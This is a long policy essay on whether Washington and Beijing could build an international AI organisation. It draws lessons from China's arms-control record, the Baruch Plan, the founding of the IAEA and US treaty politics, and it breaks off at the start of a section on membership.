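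China would probably resist any rule that let American intelligence alone trigger an inspection, given its experience with the *Yinhe*. In the summer of 1993 the United States claimed that this Chinese container ship was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before an inspection in a Saudi port found no such cargo, and the United States declined to apologise. Even so, less than four years later China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections at short notice.

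Disputes over Taiwan have interrupted contact between the US and Chinese governments more than once. China cancelled several military channels and suspended climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides had held only one round of those talks, the previous November.

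Four months after the suspension, Xi and President Joe Biden still affirmed that human beings should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Leaders can make a brief statement of that kind at a summit, but an organization needs officials who keep meeting when relations are bad, and China had stopped the talks between officials.

A treaty organization may be safer from such interruptions than a two-country dialogue, which is an argument for putting AI talks inside a wider body. China stayed in the IAEA and the OPCW in both 2022 and 2024. Leaving either would have annoyed many other governments and deprived China of a voice in decisions that affect it, whereas cancelling a bilateral meeting let it protest to Washington with few consequences. But Taiwan would complicate the founding of a wider body too, because Beijing would refuse to let Taiwan join as a state, and a body that counts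 chips could hardly ignore Taiwan's factories.

### China's record in arms control

China has joined several international bodies it did not design, usually after the disadvantages of staying out had grown or those of joining had shrunk. Some sceptics are therefore wrong to dismiss these questions on the assumption that China does not join such bodies.

China joined the IAEA in 1984, more than 25 years after the agency was founded. The People's Republic had no part in writing its statute, and Taiwan's government had occupied China's place there until 1971. By the early 1980s Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms were under way, and China planned to build nuclear power stations with foreign help. Membership made it a more acceptable customer. It also required little of China, because joining did not oblige a nuclear-armed state to open its weapons programme to inspectors. China later volunteered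 some civilian facilities for inspection under an agreement it signed in 1988.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, but China did not join until March 1992. For years Beijing had condemned the treaty as discriminatory, although China was among the states it favoured. Countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, so China could join and keep its arsenal. Staying out became politically harder after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989 and Western governments imposed sanctions. France, which was also outside the treaty, announced in June 1991 that it would join. China, about to become the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers still outside, announced its own decision to join that August, during a visit by the Japanese prime minister.

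The CWC was different because China helped to negotiate it. Chinese diplomats took part in the talks at the Conference on Disarmament from 1980, signed the convention on the day it opened in January 1993 and ratified it just before it took effect in April 1997. Its prohibitions apply equally to every member, unlike those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China also stood to gain because the convention requires Japan to destroy the large numbers of chemical weapons that its forces left in China at the end of the Second World War.

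China also negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and gave up a demand to allow nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, but it has never ratified the treaty. It kept testing during the negotiations, carried out its last announced test in July 1996 and signed in September, on the first day it could. The timing suggests that the treaty became acceptable once China had finished the tests it most needed. The United States signed on the same day, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The treaty cannot take effect until both countries and several others ratify it, so China would gain little by going first. An AI agreement could stall in the same way if each government waited for the other's legislature.

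China's clearest refusal was over three-way nuclear talks. In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration pressed China to join negotiations with Russia on a successor to New START. American officials placed Chinese flags in front of empty chairs at a meeting in Vienna. Fu Cong, then the head of arms control at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, replied that China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. At the time, the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads, and the United States had more than 3,700.

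The gap in numbers may not have been the whole reason. By 2024 the Pentagon's estimate of China's stockpile had risen above 600 warheads, but when Trump raised the idea again in August 2025, Beijing called it neither reasonable nor realistic. Perhaps the gap was still too large, or perhaps China did not want to accept limits while its arsenal was growing. The second explanation would be a bad sign for limits on AI, because China's AI industry is growing too.

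Most of the encouraging cases date from a period when China was poorer and keen to enter international institutions. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 after fifteen years of negotiation. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control club that the United States had helped start thirty years earlier. China is much stronger now, and WAICO shows that it can found its own AI organization, so evidence from the 1980s and 1990s deserves less weight than the number of cases suggests.

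However, China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, a year after Trump announced that the United States would withdraw its signature, which let China look more cooperative than the United States. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit that Britain designed and hosted. In 2024 China and the United States each backed the other's resolution on AI in the General Assembly. None of these steps put a burdensome limit on Chinese AI.

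Members of international bodies have also sometimes kept China out. In 2004 China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports. The members, including the United States, had doubts about China's export record and did not let it in.

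## What keeps Washington from offering terms China could accept

The Trump administration opposes global governance of AI and is instead building a coalition that excludes China. A later administration might think differently, but it would probably need votes in Congress, and it would have to persuade Beijing that its successors would keep any agreement.

### A refusal with one exception

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The UN transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), shows that he also listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that endanger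 progress.

This was a sharp break with earlier US policy. The first Trump administration helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and the Biden administration led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the new position to the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In it, the administration complained that international efforts tended to favour "burdensome regulations" and were open to growing Chinese influence. Its alternative was to spread American chips and models so widely that American standards would spread with them. On that view, the United States does not need an international organisation in order to lead, and creating one would mainly give other governments a chance to interfere.

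The US administration opposed even a body with no power to regulate. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI, whose main job is to write an annual report on existing research. The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as China and Russia. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", the AP reported. She also said the United States would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, but would support cooperation among "like-minded nations".

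Later that month Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that AI governance "must be local". The text of his speech repeats the sentence "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

Trump took the same position at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He said the United States would monitor AI through its Justice Department, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). More than twenty countries, most of them European, had just called for binding safety measures. Neither the United States nor China supported those measures, as Roytburg noted in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026).

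Three days after that speech, Trump and Xi agreed on the AI dialogue and incident channel. This looks like a bilateral exception to the policy rather than a change in it, because the dialogue creates no international body and Trump opposed global regulation again in Shenzhen in November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that even in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

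The administration's view of AI's risks seems to have changed. In 2025 Kratsios dismissed existential risk, and a year later Bessent wanted to compare notes with China on testing advanced models before release. This change could eventually make an international AI body easier to justify, but no senior official has said so publicly.

### The coalition without China

Pax Silica, the Trump administration's main international project on AI, is a US-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains. It began in December 2025 with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and by August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories, according to The Next Web.

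At the group's second summit, on 25 June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which thirty-five countries endorsed. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. Helberg also stressed Pax Silica's flexibility and practical projects, according to IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026).

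The State Department drafted a letter to 35 partner countries against "duplicative initiatives", warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft named neither China nor its organisation, WAICO, but its target was fairly obvious. Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, according to *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026). Despite that headline, the letter had not been sent as of 17 August, according to *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026), which cites Reuters. There seems to be no public sign that the department has sent it since.

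In November the United States and nine partners signed another Pax Silica text, the San Francisco Declaration. It set up five working groups on protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) reported that one of the declaration's aims is to reduce dependence on foreign supply chains. News of the signing appeared three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

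Washington therefore has a coalition that excludes China, and a dialogue with China that has no organisation behind it. The body that OpenAI suggested in May would have to combine the two, which would be awkward because Pax Silica's members cooperate partly to keep sensitive technology away from outsiders. They could hardly give China a seat without changing the group's purpose. A new body with a narrower job would be easier.

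### What American law requires

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. In September 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and sixteen colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and global standards for frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Those seventeen senators are about a quarter of the votes a treaty would need. A group of House members made a similar appeal, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), but the House does not vote on treaties.

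Washington has ways around the two-thirds rule. Congress can approve an international agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did for the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in 1945. Presidents can also make some agreements on their own authority or under an existing law. The United States entered Intelsat in 1964 by executive agreement, two years after Congress passed a law on satellite communications.

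A standards body could probably use one of these routes. A limit on AI development would be harder, because a 1961 law bars the executive from agreeing to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. It is unclear whether a frontier model counts as an armament, but senators would surely argue that a ceiling on training runs was militarily significant. President Richard Nixon used an act of Congress in 1972, when both houses approved an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on missile numbers.

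Export-control law would affect the body's daily work. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send controlled technology to China. Its rules generally also treat showing such technology to a Chinese citizen in the United States as an export. A secretariat with Chinese staff might therefore need licences to examine American chips or unreleased models. Published information is exempt, which makes work on standards easier.

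The department has dealt with a similar problem before. After it put the Chinese company Huawei on its restricted list in 2019, American companies held back in standards meetings that Huawei attended because they were unsure what they could lawfully share. The department wrote an exception for standards work in 2020 and broadened it in 2022. It could write a similar exception for an AI body without going to Congress, although it could withdraw that exception later.

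Congress has gone further in space. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from using its funds to cooperate bilaterally with China unless Congress authorises the work or NASA certifies that it poses no security risk. The amendment also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios now directs. In September 2011 the Justice Department advised that Congress could not constitutionally stop the president from using the office for diplomacy. The following month, congressional auditors nevertheless found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 to host Chinese officials.

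The amendment does not cover the Commerce Department, so it does not apply to CAISI. It also applies only to bilateral work, so a body with many members would raise fewer legal problems than a laboratory shared by the two governments. But Congress could easily write a similar rule for AI. The executive branch has already become more cautious. When the two governments renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies.

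Entry restrictions are the easiest of these obstacles to avoid. A proclamation that Trump signed in May 2020 bars entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which directs civilian research to military use. It applies to student and exchange visas, not diplomatic or international-official visas. But many of the Chinese scientists an AI body would want at its workshops have worked at such institutions. Founders could hold the meetings outside the United States, and the IAEA and the OPCW are both based in Europe.

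### Why the Senate approved one treaty and rejected another

Two Senate votes in the late 1990s on treaties that included China give some idea of how an AI treaty might fare. Bill Clinton was president and Republicans controlled the Senate for both votes.

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 to 26, with all 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans in favor. It attached 28 conditions, one of which forbade sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories. It voted down five others, including some that would have made the United States wait for Russia and several other suspect states to ratify first.

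On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting present. Only four Republicans voted for it.

The two treaties fared differently partly because of how the two administrations and the Senate handled them. Republican presidents had negotiated most of the chemical convention, and George H. W. Bush had signed it. Clinton's officials spent months bargaining over conditions. On the day of the vote, Clinton promised in writing that the United States would withdraw if other members misused the convention's provisions on trade and assistance. He made the promise to Majority Leader Trent Lott, who then voted yes. The test-ban treaty waited two years for a hearing, and then the Senate voted less than two weeks after scheduling the vote. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but a small group of opponents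 would not agree.

The treaties' obligations on the United States probably mattered more. Congress had already ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, so the convention required the military to give up little. It was also about to take effect with or without the United States. If the United States stayed out, American companies would face trade restrictions, and the chemical industry, which estimated that it could lose $600 million a year in exports, lobbied for approval. The test ban, by contrast, would have permanently restricted a weapon that the United States meant to keep. Senators doubted that monitors could detect very small explosions and that scientists could keep the arsenal reliable without testing.

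An AI standards treaty would look more like the chemical convention, particularly if companies needed membership to sell abroad. A treaty limiting frontier development would look more like the test ban, because it would restrict something the government considers vital and would be hard to verify. The AI industry is also less united than the chemical companies were. Roytburg reported that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to improve their models more slowly, and that Altman and Elon Musk backed the proposal but Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the fears behind it overblown.

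### The security case against admitting China

American opponents of Chinese membership worry first about theft. In 2015 Xi promised President Barack Obama that China would not steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and American officials later accused China of breaking that promise. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. Chinese officials in an AI body would meet the people who test American models and learn which weaknesses worry those testers.

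The best reply is that Ding worked for Google, not for an international organisation, and China already has ways to steal from American companies. A seat on a body that publishes standards would add very little to those. It could add a great deal if members shared training methods or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the founders could exclude both from what members share.

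A second worry is that China would use negotiations to slow American laboratories while its own caught up. A good historical example is the moratorium on nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with a large series that it had clearly prepared in advance, and the United States was not ready to respond in kind. But the moratorium had no inspections. The United States loses little by talking as long as its laboratories keep working, and it need not accept a limit until both sides can check it. The worry is therefore a better reason to put verification first than to refuse talks or membership.

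The objection about legitimacy, which Lovelace raised at the UN, is that a seat on the board would let the Chinese Communist Party present its use of AI for censorship and surveillance as one acceptable model among several, and perhaps write that view into the rules. China has had some success in UN bodies. In October 2022, the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang.

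Defenders of Chinese membership can point out that the United States sat with the Soviet Union in the IAEA for more than three decades without endorsing its political system. Trump has also already given Xi a state visit and a joint AI dialogue, so a seat on a technical committee seems unlikely to add much prestige. This reply works for a body that deals with dangerous capabilities and accidents, but less well for one that writes general principles on how governments should use AI, because Chinese and American views on that subject conflict. Security concerns seem to justify keeping several subjects out of a shared body, but not excluding China from all such bodies.

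### Whether the next president would keep the bargain

Even if Washington made a good offer, Beijing would have reason to doubt that it would last. China saw this problem first-hand when it negotiated the 2015 Iran nuclear deal alongside the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Before the deal was finished, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen".

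Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's nuclear limits. He argued that those limits would expire too soon and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. The United States restored its sanctions and later penalised a Chinese company, Zhuhai Zhenrong, for buying Iranian oil. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

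The deal was a political commitment that Obama never sent to the Senate. A treaty would be somewhat safer, since the 67 votes it needs would show support in both parties. But presidents have also left treaties that the Senate approved, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Membership of an organisation is no more secure. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, twice and rejoined it twice, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

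American policy on AI has changed just as quickly. The government went from sponsoring a UN resolution to rejecting global governance in about eighteen months. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules, and in July it reversed the decision.

Iran's experience also shows why the order of concessions matters. Iran shipped about eleven tonnes of enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of a reactor with concrete, steps that would take a long time to undo. The main American concession was sanctions relief, which Trump could cancel in a day. An AI bargain could easily have the same flaw. If China revealed where its advanced chips were, it could never take the information back, but a new president could quickly reimpose any export controls Washington had relaxed in return.

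Negotiators could reduce this risk by having the two sides exchange small, matching steps, such as an inspection of one data centre in each country, so that neither would have given up much more than the other if the arrangement collapsed. They could also use trade rules to make leaving expensive for American companies, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. Neither method would stop a president determined to leave, but China would lose less if one left.

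## Who drafts the founding text, and when the rival enters

The United States has twice proposed an international nuclear organisation and asked the Soviet Union to join. Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 but became a founding member of the IAEA in 1957. An early invitation does not explain the difference, because Soviet diplomats attended the 1946 talks from the first meeting but joined the IAEA talks after the United States and its allies had been drafting for more than a year. By then the IAEA plan demanded much less of Moscow than the Baruch Plan had, and American negotiators were more willing to change it.

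### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and Canada called for a UN commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed a month later, provided that the commission answered on security matters to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. In return, the Americans got a promise that the commission would work in stages, completing each before starting the next.

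American officials and scientists then wrote a plan among themselves, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that they thought inspection alone would fail. They instead proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if the system collapsed.

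President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to lead the negotiations. On 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an authority with "managerial control or ownership" of all dangerous atomic activities and the power to inspect and license the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

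Baruch's main addition was punishment for violations. The earlier report had left it out to avoid suggesting distrust of Moscow, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch wanted penalties to be swift, and he wanted to prevent any state from using its Security Council veto to protect a violator. He warned that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year.

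Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. States would first sign a convention against making, keeping or using atomic weapons, and within three months would destroy any existing ones, which only the United States had. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. A committee would work on inspection and sanctions, and the veto would remain.

The Soviet position moved a little that autumn. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, uses Stalin's cables to describe the change. In October a Soviet physicist warned that his delegation seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal from his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make some decisions by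 majority vote.

The commission approved a report containing Baruch's main points by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), who covered the meeting for the New York Herald Tribune, dates the vote to 30 December 1946 in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. Many histories give 31 December, which was the deadline for submitting the report. Gromyko had asked to go through the American proposals item by item, but Baruch moved to adopt the whole report.

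Kihss was too hopeful in thinking that the veto over punishment was the only major disagreement left. A cable sent that evening by the Australian delegation at the United Nations (1946) lists two more Soviet objections, that the report did not put the control system under the Security Council and that a ban on the weapons should come first.

Baruch had won over every member except the Soviet Union, whose consent he most needed, and its ally. The report still had to go to the Security Council, where in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed an American resolution on the commission's work, State Department records show.

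### The sequencing problem

Both plans were supposed to end with no atomic weapons and some form of international control. The two governments disagreed about the order of the steps because either government might stop partway. Baruch left the timetable to later negotiation, but the American order was roughly as follows.

| Step | What the Soviet Union gives up | What the United States gives up | Position if the process stops here |
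|---|---|---|---|
| The authority surveys the world's uranium | Secrecy about its deposits | Very little | The United States has its bombs and a better idea of how soon Moscow could build one |
| The authority takes over mines and dangerous plants | The means to build a first bomb | Its own plants, on a timetable still to be settled | The United States still has its stockpile |
| Controls are fully working | Nothing more | Its bombs and its manufacturing secrets | Neither side has bombs, but American scientists have experience of making them |

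Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected at the time that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play (American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies) and that the plan required it to show both at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could leave after the first step having lost almost nothing. Baruch's timetable gave the United States a way to stop the whole process, even as he tried to abolish the Soviet veto over punishment.

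The order of steps the Soviets proposed was just as dangerous for the Americans, who would destroy their bombs within three months, before anyone had agreed on how to inspect Soviet laboratories. If the talks then failed, Moscow would have the larger army in Europe and perhaps a secret bomb programme. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home and relying on the bomb instead. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official, later judged that by January 1947 even Soviet acceptance of the American plan "would leave the United States naked" (cited in Wu's 1972 congressional study, also called *The Baruch Plan*).

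Small, matching steps might make an AI bargain safer, but they were hard to devise in 1946 because the two sides had very different things to give up. The United States could rebuild bombs it had destroyed, but the Soviet Union could not hide its uranium deposits again once it had revealed them.

In January 1952, after testing its own bomb, the Soviet Union proposed that the ban and the controls take effect at the same time, according to an American chronology published by ICAAD, an advocacy group. This would have settled, in principle, the dispute over which should come first. But the proposal also barred the control body from interfering in states' domestic affairs, so the two sides could still argue about what inspectors were allowed to do.

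An AI agreement could easily run into the same problem, for example over whether China declares its data centres before or after American laboratories accept a limit. The two countries are closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons in 1946, so equal concessions should be easier to find. But Zaidi and Dafoe argue that AI is harder to verify than nuclear weapons. They also note that a country gains little from more warheads once its arsenal can survive a first strike, while AI has no obvious point at which extending a lead stops mattering.

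### Whether different wording could have worked

Historians disagree about whether 1946 was a missed chance. In *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, Chace (1996) describes how Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state who oversaw the March report, led that year's push for international control. The article's introduction suggests that there might have been no Cold War if Acheson had succeeded.

Wu's study gives some support to the view that American negotiators could have done better. The officials who wrote the American plan spent very little time on what the Soviet Union would need in order to accept it. When Moscow conceded majority voting in "appropriate cases", Baruch could have asked which cases it meant, which Bechhoefer thought would have moved the argument to a less sensitive subject. Joseph Lieberman, another historian Wu cites, suggested that Stalin might have accepted foreign inspectors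 if Washington had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. Wu considered this impossible to prove or disprove.

Most of the evidence about Stalin, however, suggests that he would not have given up the bomb. He ordered a crash programme to build one in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, Arkady Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) concludes that Truman and Baruch would not have compromised either. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

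The pessimists seem to have the better case. Gromyko was recalling Stalin's intentions four decades later, but his account fits what Stalin was doing at the time. A compromise on the veto would probably have changed little, because the only punishment likely to stop a great power was war, and no voting rule could make war safe. But Baruch's refusal to compromise on the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to reject the plan, so Washington never learned how much inspection the Soviet Union would have accepted.

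An earlier approach to the Soviet Union might have had a slightly better chance. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb project and begin talks on control. Stalin would then have heard about the bomb from his allies as well as his spies, but he would still have had good reason to want one.

### From Eisenhower's speech to the IAEA Statute

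By the end of 1953 Stalin was dead and both the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb. On 8 December President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the leading nuclear states, including the Soviet Union, give some of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency. The agency would store it and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. Eisenhower said this could begin "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection.

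Washington took the idea to Moscow before it drafted anything with its allies. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles sent an outline of the agency in March 1954. Molotov replied in April but mostly ignored the outline, according to the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, an internal account from 1956. He insisted that governments first renounce the use of atomic weapons, and he objected that nuclear power stations would produce more material for bombs. He was right about the risk, as India showed in 1974 when it carried out a nuclear test using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

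The Americans replied that they felt free to go ahead with other countries and that the Soviet Union would always be welcome. That summer they approached Britain and Canada, then added France, Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal. The last four were chosen mainly because they produced uranium. The United States, Britain and Canada did the drafting, starting from a British text, and showed the result to the other five in March 1955. American officials considered inviting India and Brazil too, since the group had no member from Asia or Latin America. They held back partly because eight countries already seemed like a lot for drafting.

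Meanwhile Moscow was slowly changing its mind. In November 1954 it stopped insisting that the pledge on weapons come first. In July 1955 it said it would join the talks and offered the agency 50 kilograms of fissile material. Washington sent it the eight-country draft that month, and in August sent the draft to all 84 members of the UN and its specialised agencies. Soviet and Western experts also spent several days in Geneva discussing how to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In July Moscow had wanted little more than a clearing house, but by October it supported an agency with its own inspectors. The State Department thought the Geneva meeting might explain the change.

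On 1 October the Soviet government sent comments on the draft and suggested a meeting to revise it. The Americans quickly issued their own invitations to keep Moscow from calling the meeting. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the original eight. Adding them also answered complaints in the General Assembly that most future members had no say in the text.

The twelve governments negotiated in Washington from late February to April 1956. The Americans arrived with extensive revisions, including stronger safeguards than those in the August draft. The group unanimously adopted a new text that, according to an American report in the National Security Archive, kept the substance of the more important US proposals. So the safeguards became stronger after the Soviet Union entered. Moscow probably found this easier to accept because the inspectors would mainly visit countries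 that received the agency's help.

Moscow got part of what it had asked for in October. The agency would report to the General Assembly and, when necessary, to the Security Council. It would respect states' sovereign rights during inspections, and its board would be larger. But Moscow failed to get membership opened to every state from the start. Only members of the UN or its specialised agencies could be founders, which shut out the People's Republic of China. In 1954 Dulles had refused to join any conference that treated Beijing as having a special responsibility for world peace.

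A conference of 81 states considered the text in New York that autumn. Changing it required a two-thirds majority, according to US Atomic Energy Commission minutes published by ICAAD, and India was working to weaken the safeguards. The Soviet Union, which had accepted them in the spring, now supported India. Delegates removed the agency's power to approve each use of the fissile by-products from its projects, though it could still require countries to deposit any surplus. Another American account in the National Security Archive suggests that they kept the formula for the board because changing it would have reopened the question of the places meant for Poland and Czechoslovakia. The conference approved the Statute in October 1956, and it took effect on 29 July 1957.

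Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* gives several reasons for the Soviet decision to take part. Moscow hoped for political influence and scientific cooperation, and it did not want the United States to dominate the peaceful use of atomic energy worldwide. The American threat to proceed without the Soviet Union may have worked because staying out would have made that domination more likely. But relations had also improved after Stalin's death, and it is hard to separate the two effects. Bechhoefer's *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) called the talks a unique episode in postwar diplomacy, which is a reason not to assume the same approach would work again.

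### What the founders dropped

The IAEA's founders left out nearly everything in the 1946 plan that would have restrained the United States or the Soviet Union.

| Subject | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Soviet plan, 1946 | IAEA Statute, 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing bombs | Disposal once controls work | Destruction within three months | No limits |
| Dangerous plants | International ownership or management | National ownership | National ownership |
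| Inspection | All countries | Details to follow the ban | Projects the agency helps, and others that states submit |
| Punishment | No veto | National laws, with the Security Council veto kept | Loss of the agency's help and of membership rights; Security Council veto kept |

The founders avoided the sequencing problem because neither power had to give up anything vital. States offered the agency only a tiny part of their material, so it mattered much less who went first.

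The agency's role grew after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, because the treaty required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. A modest body can therefore become a stronger one. But the new requirement did not apply to the United States or the Soviet Union, which negotiated limits on their own arsenals separately.

### Testing the phrase "an IAEA for AI"

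People who call for "an IAEA for AI" often want an organisation that can restrain the most advanced developers. In that respect, their proposal is closer to the Baruch Plan. An AI body modelled on the IAEA as founded in 1957 would have the United States and China supply models or computing power to other countries and check how those countries used them, while leaving American and Chinese laboratories alone.

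Altman's proposal to share AI with participants that follow the rules is fairly close to this. China might well join such a body, particularly if it could also supply AI. The body could make it harder for third countries to misuse the AI they received, but it would do nothing to stop a dangerous training run in California or Beijing.

The comparison is also weaker because copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. With uranium, they can weigh the material and ask where any missing part went. An AI agency would have more control if it supplied access to models on computers it supervised, though a government could avoid this supervision by downloading a free model.

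Defenders of the phrase may be thinking of today's IAEA, which has much wider inspections. That is a better model for controlling the spread of dangerous AI to new countries. But today's agency cannot impose sanctions itself, and Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group, not the agency, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.

### Choices for the drafters of an AI body

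The IAEA's history suggests that a rival may accept a text that others began, which supports starting on technical standards without China. For limits on AI development, China would need to be among the first drafters. Ten governments voted for Baruch's plan, but it still needed the Soviet Union's consent.

Washington could also show Beijing an outline before agreeing on a text with its allies, as Dulles did with Moscow. The new AI dialogue would be an obvious place to do it. If China refused, the United States could proceed without it and leave the invitation open, after a delay of a few months at most. But the threat to proceed would put less pressure on China than it did on the Soviet Union, because Beijing can offer other countries membership in WAICO.

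What China can still change when it joins matters more than the date it joins. The Soviet Union joined the IAEA talks while twelve governments were still revising the articles. Had it waited for the New York conference, it would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the delegates to change anything. The founders of an AI body should probably invite China before they agree on the board, the budget and inspection rules, because allies who have just finished a difficult negotiation will not want to reopen it.

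The founders could also leave more out of the founding text. Morehead Patterson, the American ambassador who led the early IAEA drafting, wanted a broad framework and left details such as the location of the headquarters for later. This saves time and gives a late arrival something to negotiate. But if the founders already control the board, they may end up deciding the remaining questions themselves.

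An interim agreement would go further by fixing a date for renegotiation, as Intelsat's founders did in 1964. The difficult part is deciding what happens if the members fail to agree by then. If the interim terms continue, the United States has little reason to give up its advantages, but if the whole agreement expires, any member can threaten to let the body collapse. A better rule might let the leader's special powers expire while testing and incident reporting continue.

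A general promise to review the text later would be much weaker. The IAEA Statute required members to consider a review at their fifth annual conference. Only three amendments have taken effect, and all concern the board.

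## Who may join, and what staying out costs

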